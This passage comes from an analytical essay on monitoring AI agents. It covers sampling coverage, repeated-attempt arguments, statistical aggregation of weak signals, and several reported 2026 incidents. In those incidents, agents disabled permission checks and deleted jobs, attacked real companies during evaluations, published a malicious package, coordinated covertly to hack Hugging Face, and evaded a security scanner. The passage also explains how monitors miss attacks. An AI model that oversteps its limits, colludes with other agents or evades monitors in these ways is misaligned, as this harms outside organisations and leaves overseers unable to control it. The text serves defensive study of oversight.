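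Randomly sampling even a tiny share of calls is much better than sampling none. If a stream contained 50 million calls a week, a 0.02% sample would include 10,000 of them, and a behaviour that occurred in one call in 1,000 would appear about ten times. The inconsistency of Anthropic's 0.02% draw is therefore a weakness, because if some traffic was missing from the draw for weeks at a time, the sample can't be used to estimate how often a behaviour occurred in that traffic.

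Some exclusions are accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the largest known case. For eleven months, until April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models had conversations without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the engineering failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, attributes this to a setting meant for internal testing. The setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged.

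The conversations were still in storage, and Anthropic later had a model scan them. Staff checked 62 flagged conversations that were not part of deliberate safety testing and found no concerning misuse. Still, the gap had distorted the company's view of its own safety. In February, while the classifiers were off, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised that rating to low.

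A coverage figure based on the system's design would not have revealed this gap, because the design showed the classifiers as running. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending known violations through a filter to check that it still detects them. If Anthropic had sent some through the contractors' route, the first test would have exposed the problem.

### The argument from repeated attempts, step by step

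Anthropic's argument that repeated attempts make up for partial coverage has four steps:

1. A model that attempts something seriously harmful will probably make several attempts.
2. Some of those attempts will fall on traffic that a monitor reads.
3. The pipeline will bring at least one of them to a person's attention.
4. Staff will then find the other attempts and undo the damage.

The second step depends partly on the models not knowing where the gaps are. When Anthropic asked them to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they did not name the real ones. This evidence is useful but limited, because a model that can't guess a weakness when asked might still come across it while working on the company's code, and a misaligned model might not answer honestly.

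The first step rests on the earlier calculation for a model that takes each of *n* opportunities to attack with probability *p*. Its chance of attacking exactly once, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), has the derivative *n*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2)(1 − *np*) with respect to *p*. The derivative is zero at *p* = 1/*n*, which is why that value gives the highest chance. Substituting it gives (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1), which tends to 1/*e* as *n* grows. The chance of any other outcome, meaning no attack or several, is

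P(none or several) = 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

which tends to 63% and is already 56% for three opportunities. The footnote in which Anthropic gives this result omits the leading "1 −", so the formula as printed is the chance of exactly one attack. The 63% that it states is correct.

That 63% combines two very different outcomes. In about 37% of cases the model never attacks, and in only about 26% does it attack more than once. The argument needs to know how often a model that attacks at all will attack again, and that depends on how many attacks to expect. For large *n*:

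| Expected number of attacks (*np*) | None | Exactly one | Two or more | Exactly one, if there is any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 3% |

At the attack rate Anthropic considers, a model that attacks at all has a 58% chance of attacking only once. So the calculation shows only that a model can't reliably attack exactly once by choosing at random, which is a narrower claim than the first step makes. The argument requires repeated attacks, and these are almost certain if the model has a strong tendency to attack. A model with a very weak tendency will probably never attack, but if it does, there will usually be no second attempt to catch.

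Correlated misses, like the two deletions, can severely weaken the argument. Suppose half of all misaligned models would attack only through a scaffold where the monitors catch every attack, and the other half only through one that the monitors skip. Average recall is 50%. If misses were independent, five attacks by the same model would lead to at least one detection 97% of the time. In this example the chance is still 50%, because the monitors never read the second group's attacks.

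Anthropic's tests suggest that misses cluster by attack strategy. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the pipeline. The later monitor held up against about three-quarters of the tester's moderately elaborate strategies, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. Anthropic acknowledges that its defence would be weaker if someone had planted instructions in the training data for evading the monitors.

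Monitoring that relies on repeated attempts to reveal an attacker can fail after a single success. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its instructions to discourage later attacks. The first success then removes the evidence that further attempts would have supplied. Even when attacks are repeated, detection may come late. If each attack has a 25% chance of being caught, an average of three will get through before the first detection. If the chance is 0.2%, the average is 499.

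thezvi doubts the third step for a different reason. Staff already see and tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour, so an attempt at something catastrophic would have to look different from the recklessness they are used to. A reviewer might read the one transcript that mattered and file it with the rest.

### Harm on thinly sampled traffic

Repeated attempts do least to improve detection when monitors review almost none of the activity, and the cyber incidents of 2026 may be an example. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that all the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred in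 traffic sampled at 0.2%.

If each of the 17 actions had been a single call sampled at 0.2%, the chance of reading even one would have been about 3%. Later calls in the same runs would have raised that chance somewhat. But the 0.2% figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statements. In April it said offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations. On 31 August it said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It added that its monitoring work had especially missed third-party evaluations. The true rate for these incidents may therefore have been either zero or higher than 0.2%.

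A small random sample is very likely to miss a rare harm. Anthropic found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts. A random 0.2% sample, or about 280 transcripts, would have had a 0.6% chance of including any of the three. Anthropic would have had to sample about 21% of the transcripts to have an even chance of including at least one.

### The agent that nobody was monitoring

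An incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when activity isn't logged. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring the employee's use of AI. The agent followed outdated instructions and started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Those agents were also outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

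According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, people discovered this case only because of the deletion. It is separate from the two deletions by Mythos Preview, which a monitor flagged and the second stage then held back. In this case the monitor had nothing to flag, and raising the sampling rate on monitored traffic from 25% to 100% would have made no difference.

People noticed the agent because it broke something others were using. Anthropic counts on this kind of discovery as an additional safeguard, since its staff review the models' work and run into their mistakes. But people are more likely to notice failures that disrupt their work. If the agent had copied sensitive files and left the jobs alone, it might have finished without anyone knowing it had run. We can therefore infer very little from one such discovery about how many other agents were running unmonitored.

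The case also shows why the share of traffic monitored is a poor measure of safety on its own. A company could monitor 99% of its agents' activity and still be badly exposed if the remaining 1% included agents with no permission checks on its most sensitive machines. An average sampling rate would have to be weighted by what the agents can access, and none of Anthropic's published figures is weighted this way.

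Anthropic says it now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. When it published the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended that monitoring to most other internal agent use and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which is close to what happened here.

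The announcement gave no sampling rates for the newly covered traffic, and a 0.2% sample would miss far more than a 25% sample. The change for cybersecurity evaluations was more definite. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously, including the model's reasoning and network activity. The monitor has to be set up with the limits of the exercise, alert a person if the model exceeds them, and end the run. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

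### Choosing before or after a run

A developer that can't afford to have a monitor read everything must choose what the monitor reads, either when an activity starts or after it ends. Software engineers face the same choice of timing in distributed tracing, which records how a request travels through the many programs of a large computer system. In head sampling, which Google's tracing system Dapper used, the system decides whether to keep a request's trace when the request starts. In tail sampling, the system waits until the request has finished and decides based on what happened, for example by keeping the trace of every request that failed. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit, supports both methods.

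Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs and its monitor can read 100 of them. In ten of the runs, an agent deleted many files. If the company chooses 1% of runs at random as they start, it has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. If it waits until the runs have finished, it can read all ten and still choose 90 others at random.

Choosing runs at the start has advantages too. An agent can't avoid review by making its run look dull, because the choice is made before it acts. The sample also represents all runs equally, which makes it easy to estimate how common a behaviour is. A rule applied at the end catches only what its author thought to include. For example, a rule about mass deletions would miss an agent that copied a password file, and the 90 random runs would be the only chance of finding it.

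Anthropic's system resembles tail sampling applied to single calls. The sampling rate for a call depends on whether the agent used a tool, and everything the completion-only monitor flags goes to a second monitor. This directs more review to riskier activity, but it relies on the completion-only monitor and the eligibility rules to identify what is risky.

In tracing, head sampling saves storage because the system usually doesn't record the requests it leaves out. An AI developer that copied this practice would have no logs of the runs it didn't sample. It would do better to store every transcript and sample only what the monitors read, since reading takes the most resources. If the sample turned out to be badly chosen, the developer could draw another from the stored transcripts.

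A developer that can't store full transcripts for some of its agents can still record that they exist. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* suggests that an independent service issue a receipt for each task before it starts, with an identifier and the settings in use. Software can then compare the receipts with the logs and report any run that left no transcript. In the case of the unmonitored agent at Anthropic, such receipts could have revealed the additional agents, and that their permission checks were off, before any of them deleted a job.

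## Patterns that no single event reveals

Even a monitor that reads every transcript can miss an *aggregate signal*, evidence of harm that appears only when someone examines many events together. Aggregate signals take at least four forms, and the developer has to score a different unit for each.

The simplest of these patterns is repetition. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request looks the same either way. A reviewer can recognize the click farm only from the number of requests and their targets. Monitoring therefore needs to score the whole account, or a group of accounts if the operator spreads the clicks among several.

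A user can also split a harmful task into harmless steps. One request might ask for a list of a company's staff, the next for an email about resetting passwords, and a third for a web form that stores what people type. If all the steps are in one conversation, a monitor can find the pattern by scoring the whole transcript. If the user starts a new conversation for each step, the monitor has to score all the account's conversations together.

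In slow drift, behaviour changes so gradually that no event differs much from the one before. A user may steer a conversation towards a forbidden subject over ten turns, or a model may develop an unwanted behaviour over weeks of training. Detecting this drift requires reviewing a sequence of events over time, such as a transcript, an account's history or a training run.

Finally, several accounts or agents may coordinate, each doing a small part of the work. The developer then has to find out who belongs to the group before scoring it.

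### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless events follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmful campaign raises the mean by 0.5, and the monitor flags any event that scores above 3. It flags 0.62% of the campaign's events and 0.14% of harmless ones. Over 100 events, the campaign has a 46% chance of at least one flag (1 − (1 − 0.0062)^100), and a harmless account has a 13% chance.

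The developer could instead combine an account's *n* scores into one:

combined score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / √*n*

Dividing by √*n* keeps the standard deviation at 1, so a harmless account's combined score varies as much as a single harmless event's score. The campaign's combined score averages 0.5 × √*n*, which is 5 for 100 events. The same threshold of 3 catches the campaign 98% of the time and flags 0.14% of harmless accounts.

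The difference is large in a review queue. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are running such campaigns, and every account produces 100 events:

| An account is flagged if | Campaigns flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one event scores above 3 | 46 | about 126,000 | 0.04% |
| Its combined score is above 3 | 98 | about 1,350 | 7% |

If a reviewer has to read ten transcripts to judge an account, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week can judge five accounts a week. If the team picked accounts at random, it would find a campaign about every three weeks in the second queue and about every ten years in the first. A stricter threshold for single events doesn't solve the problem. The developer would have to raise the threshold to 4.2 to flag only 0.14% of harmless accounts, and the monitor would then catch about 1% of the campaigns.

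The combined score can also miss attacks. An attacker can hide a campaign by doing a lot of ordinary work on the same account. If only ten of the account's 100 events belong to the campaign, the combined score averages 0.5 and the test catches the campaign 0.6% of the time. A single blatant event that scores 6 raises the combined score by only 0.6 but easily exceeds the single-event threshold, so a developer needs both tests.

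Adding up scores can't reveal a click farm if a request to click a button gets the same score whether it comes from a tester or a fraudster. The campaign then leaves the mean score unchanged, and even 10,000 such scores give no evidence of fraud. Adding scores helps only when each harmful event looks slightly worse than a harmless one. To find a click farm, the monitor has to examine something else about the account, such as how often it clicks on the same advertisement. Anthropic's method of summarising each account's interactions keeps that kind of detail, which is lost when each event is reduced to a score.

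### Checking after every event

The calculation assumes that the developer waits for 100 events and tests once. Testing after every event could catch a campaign sooner, but it also gives each harmless account 100 chances to cross the threshold. Statisticians have two classic methods for this problem.

In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test. After each event, it calculates how many times more likely a campaign would be to produce the scores so far than a harmless account would. In the example, an event with score *x* multiplies this ratio by *e*^(0.5*x* − 0.125). Testing stops when the ratio is high enough to flag the account or low enough to clear it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related method, E-valuator, for telling failed agent runs from successful ones. It flags a run when the ratio reaches 1/α, which guarantees that it will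 flag at most a share α of successful runs, however often the developer checks. In the example, a limit of 1,000 would flag at most 0.1% of harmless accounts, and the campaign would reach it after just under 60 events on average.

A ratio that covers the whole history works less well for an account that turns harmful later. After 1,000 harmless events, the ratio would be so low that a campaign would need about another 1,000 events to bring it back to where it started. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

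*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

The developer flags the account when the running total *G* reaches a limit *h*. The amount subtracted from each score, *k*, is commonly set halfway between the harmless and harmful means, which is 0.25 here. Four events that score 1.0, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9 then give totals of 0.75, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.70. During a campaign the total rises by an average of 0.25 per event, while a harmless account's total keeps falling back to zero. With *h* = 8, the test raises a false alarm about once in 740 harmless events, the same rate as the single-event threshold of 3, but it flags the campaign after an average of about 29 events instead of 161.

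*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Page's test provably has the shortest delay for a given false alarm rate. The proof assumes that the developer knows how scores behave before and after the change. If the campaign shifts the mean by only 0.1, the average delay in the example rises from 29 events to about 260. The total then tends to fall even during the campaign, so an alarm depends on a chance run of high scores. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how AI agents reuse what they have learned, notes that analyses of badly tuned versions of the test have mostly assumed that the total still rises after the change.

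A developer can set the baseline without examples of harm. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes cumulative-sum alarms fitted only to healthy agent runs. But such an alarm indicates a change, which may be harmless. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible sources of drift, including users' prompts, the model, its tools and its refusal policy. If a developer releases a new model that writes more openly about risks, thousands of harmless accounts could set off alarms in the same week.

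### When an account's scores move together

All these figures assume that an account's event scores are independent of each other, which is unlikely for real accounts. A security researcher's harmless transcripts might all score somewhat high because they mention attacks. The monitor may also make the same scoring error on every transcript written in a particular style.

If every pair of an account's scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the combined score is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ instead of 1. With 100 events and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10.9, and the threshold of 3 flags 18% of harmless accounts, up from 0.14%. Raising the threshold to 9.9 restores the old false alarm rate, but the test then catches only 7% of campaigns, down from 98%. If the correlation were 0.01, a threshold set for the same false alarm rate would still catch 71%.

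Collecting more events hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.1 between events, 100 events carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of events can carry more information than ten independent ones. Comparing an account with its own past removes the steady part of its scores, so the security researcher no longer stands out, but it also hides an account that has been running a campaign since it opened. A developer should therefore set the threshold from the combined scores of real accounts rather than from the formula for independent events.

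### Experiments with monitors that read the history

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested whether earlier messages help a monitor recognise a harmful task that a user has split into steps. It used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from a dataset that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Each harmful task had three to thirteen requests. A language model wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls. Monitors scored each conversation from 1 to 10 as it grew, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations.

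The team also recorded when each monitor first raised a flag. They counted the flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and before the action that completed the task.

| What the monitor judged | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of all requests so far | 96% | 17% |
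| The agent's current action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history cut the share of missed tasks from 22% to 4%. One of Chen and colleagues' own prompts did about as well, with 94% flagged and 14% well timed. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that did no direct harm. That matters little to a reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards, but a blocking monitor would interrupt the user before the agent had done anything wrong. The timing figures also somewhat overstate performance, because the team chose the thresholds on the same conversations it used for testing.

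The monitor that judged combined intent did no better than chance at detecting a different attack, in which a tool's output contains the harmful instruction. The monitor that judged the agent's actions detected both kinds of attack very well. The 10% false positive rate is also far too high for routine use. Each task in the test was contained in a single transcript, so the results don't show what happens when a user spreads the steps over several conversations.

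Giving a monitor a longer history may not be enough to reveal a pattern spread across events. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and the only monitor that caught it kept a running record of suspicious signs as they built up. Anthropic's test with 200,000 tokens of harmless padding is consistent with this, since its monitor caught less as the text grew longer.

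Yan and colleagues used Page's test to detect users gradually talking a model out of its safety rules over several turns. Their detector, SafeDream, estimates the risk of each turn from the model's internal activity, subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to a running total. On three benchmarks, it raised the alarm an average of 1.1 to 1.2 turns before the model complied. Five filters that judged each turn separately raised it slightly after the model had complied. SafeDream's false positive rate was 7% to 8%, compared with 12% to 24% for the filters.

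The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accumulating evidence, because SafeDream also reads internal activity that the filters can't access and simulates how the conversation might continue. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulation was mainly responsible for the early warnings, while the running total mainly reduced false alarms. A developer with a long review queue may benefit more from fewer false alarms than from earlier warnings.

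### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

OpenAI adopted whole-run monitoring after a model it had trained to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions during limited internal use. Earlier evaluations had not revealed these actions, and OpenAI paused access to the model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a case in which the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI concludes that a monitor has to judge what outcome a sequence of actions is working towards, as well as whether each action is allowed.

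The case is weaker evidence for this than it first seems, because the model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read the reasoning for a single step might have caught the attempt, so what a step-by-step check misses depends partly on whether it covers the reasoning.

OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran.

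OpenAI gives no catch rate or false alarm rate. It says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Asking the user takes none of the safety team's review time, but the user wants the task finished and may have little reason to look closely.

### What monitoring saw before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the largest known case of coordination between agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

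OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that its staff and monitoring tools had noticed related activity several times:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's significance in early July |
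| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
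| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity linked to the same service | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

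This loss differs from those in the previous sections because people saw several of the events. They treated the scanning and the failed service as separate problems, and the leaders who might have connected them didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Nobody scored the alerts as a set. A simple rule could have helped, such as reopening an earlier alert whenever a new one involves the same evaluation or service. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

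METR's account also shows how much one agent's transcript leaves out. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which makes little sense to a reviewer who sees only one run.

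METR's reconstruction has gaps beyond the missing activity and falsified commands already mentioned. Its team worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Still, OpenAI might not have needed group scoring to detect the attack. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so their reasoning contained plenty of evidence. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also tested a reviewer that checks individual tool calls, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tried. Both claims come from OpenAI's own later analysis, and it published no false alarm rates with them. But they suggest that the main problem was coverage, since before the incident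 OpenAI had focused this kind of monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads such as the evaluation.

The agents on the board were also not especially rare. If OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents, 1,200 would be 2.4% of them, and reading 50 random runs would have given a reviewer a 70% chance of seeing at least one. Scoring the agents as a group would have helped more in judging how serious the problem was. A reviewer might dismiss one agent's note to another as a curiosity, but not a thousand messages in a few hours, and software can count messages without judging any of them.

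OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation runs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company now examines the agents' reasoning and the tools they use much more closely. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In its public summary, OpenAI adds that safeguards need to work at the speed of the agents. The attack lasted about three days, so a weekly summary of group activity would have been too slow.

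### A flat rate with rising severity

The same investigation produced an example of slow drift. OpenAI looked for unauthorised communication between agents in the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during training, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

A monitor that only counted flags would have shown no change. To see the change, a developer has to compare the severity scores of individual events over the course of the run, which is another reason to store scores as well as flags. OpenAI ran this search after the attack, when it knew what to look for, so even severity scores might not have revealed the trend at the time.

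### The cost of joining events

Every additional way of grouping events creates more chances for a false alarm. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a developer tested every pair for coordination with a threshold of 3, it would expect about 675 million false alarms. To cut these to about 50, it would have to raise the threshold to roughly 6.4. Two accounts that each contributed 50 events to a campaign would then have a 9% chance of raising an alarm. The chance would be 76% if each contributed 100 events.

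A developer can avoid most of these comparisons by testing only accounts that have something in common, such as a payment method or a file. In the Hugging Face case, the shared service was the link. This approach misses groups without a visible link, and a careful attacker would try to avoid leaving one.

Joining events also subjects people who have done nothing wrong to closer surveillance. When an account is falsely flagged, a reviewer may see months of conversations instead of the single one exposed by a falsely flagged transcript. Reading ten transcripts from each of the 1,350 harmless accounts in the earlier example would mean opening 13,500 harmless conversations. Sumers and colleagues raise a similar privacy concern about people reading traffic that no classifier has flagged. Anthropic restricts access to its summaries in the same way as access to the original conversations.

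Pramod and colleagues described monitoring as surveillance of users and measured one of its drawbacks by testing conversations in which the model refused the first harmful step, so no harm followed. With most of the models tested, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Some of those users may have had bad intentions, but an account-level total would keep counting every refused request against the user, even one that was only clumsily worded.

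The privacy objection is much weaker for a developer's own agents. The runs in the Hugging Face incident were evaluations and contained no customer conversations, so OpenAI could have compared them without exposing anyone's private life. For consumer chats, a developer has a stronger reason to link events only when it can't find a specific harm, such as a click farm, any other way.

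## Harms nobody thought to look for, and the case for keeping unflagged logs

OpenAI could trace the rise in serious unauthorised messages only because it still had the training records when it knew what to search for. Unforeseen harms are often found this way, in records made before anyone knew what to look for. A developer writes a monitor's instructions before the monitor reads anything, so it mostly flags what the developer was already concerned about. If the transcripts are stored, the developer can later check them for things nobody had thought of when the agent ran.

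This is the main argument for keeping transcripts that no monitor flagged. It holds only if the transcript contains the evidence, the developer still has it when the question comes up, somebody searches that part of the store, and the search recognises what it finds. The chance of finding an old harm is then a product, like end-to-end recall:

chance of finding it = share recorded × share still stored × share searched × search's recall

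Suppose a developer records 95% of its harmful transcripts and still has half of those when it looks. If it searches 80% of the ones it still has and recognises 90% of the ones it searches, it will find about 34% of the total. The developer can repeat a search that was too narrow or too crude, but it can't recover a transcript that it never recorded or has deleted.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

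On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and had found three incidents by the end of the second.

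The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the company as real and stopped.

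Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed the activity. Quite possibly nobody would have found out without the stored runs.

thezvi asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice a badly misbehaving model if it overlooked these runs until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. He overstates the scale, because he takes 141,006 as the number of runs with open internet access, while Anthropic counts runs in which Claude *could* have obtained it. But his objection doesn't depend on the number. The runs had been in storage since as early as April, and no routine process had picked them out.

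### Why no monitor had raised an alarm

These evaluations measure what a model can do without safeguards, so Anthropic leaves out the classifiers and monitoring it adds to released models. It acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic also used the stored transcripts to test what its monitors would have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, gives results for three systems. The cyber classifiers guard released models against misuse. The auto-mode classifier checks each action an agent proposes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The offline monitor is the internal pipeline, including its second stage.

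| System | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions blocked | 55% | 66% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | about 50% during the attack | about 1% | incident flagged, no rate given |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but also ordinary exercises. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of the instructions, probably because the instructions described an attack. If the classifiers flag every run in an evaluation, the flags don't help a reviewer find the six that matter.

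The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because it relied on the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. Access to the reasoning usually helps a monitor a great deal, as OpenAI's and METR's tests showed, but in this case the reasoning concealed the attack. A 1% flag rate is also about what an earlier version of the monitor produced on ordinary internal traffic, so the run would not have stood out.

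The internal research model's incident was nearly the opposite. The monitor would probably have missed it if the model hadn't identified the harm and written about it.

Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch all this behaviour. But Anthropic built them to detect escapes from test environments, so their success doesn't show how well they would catch a harm nobody had foreseen.

Better instructions could catch some unforeseen harms at the time. The offline monitors look for severe violations of the user's intent, weakened security, deliberate sabotage, attempts to avoid observation, and anything that contributes to eight listed risk pathways. None of these explicitly mentions an attack on an outside company, yet the monitor flagged Opus 4.7's attack, so a language model can go somewhat beyond its literal instructions. thezvi would also have the monitor flag anything it can't explain.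 That seems worth trying, though it would not have helped with Mythos 5, because the monitor had a wrong explanation for the behavior.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had many transcripts to review, so in July it relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which AI agents look for relevant material. The agents missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, although those runs also had internet access.

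In that run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to abandon it failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times during the run. It eventually gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected more passwords and read one person's private information.

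Anthropic initially missed the incident because its search didn't cover the transcript, which it had recorded and kept. It recognised the incident once it searched in the right place. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked which periods, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were only three incidents. Those were the right questions, because the number of runs searched, even when large, doesn't measure how many relevant runs were left out.

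Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
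2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage has an advantage over a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because a public network address appears in a tool's output whether or not the model believes the network is real. Mythos 5 therefore could not have avoided detection at that stage through what it wrote. It might have misled Claude in the second stage, but the search did identify its run.

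Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search has high recall. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%, and even that is optimistic because the people who designed the search already knew about the four cases. Anthropic could estimate recall better by planting several hundred altered transcripts, each with a different kind of outside attack, and counting how many pass both stages.

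The result is also limited to the question Anthropic asked. If an agent had deleted a colleague's files without going online, the transcript would not have met the first stage's criteria for keeping it. To find such deletions, a developer has to search again with a different first stage.

Anthropic did not have access to some relevant logs. Its September assessment doesn't cover the attacks on real targets during the UK AI Security Institute's tests in late July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company had not yet reviewed those transcripts. A developer can't search another organisation's logs until that organisation shares them, though outside testers can run the same search themselves. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

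### Asking a second question of the same transcript

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, and now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards concluding the targets were simulated, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

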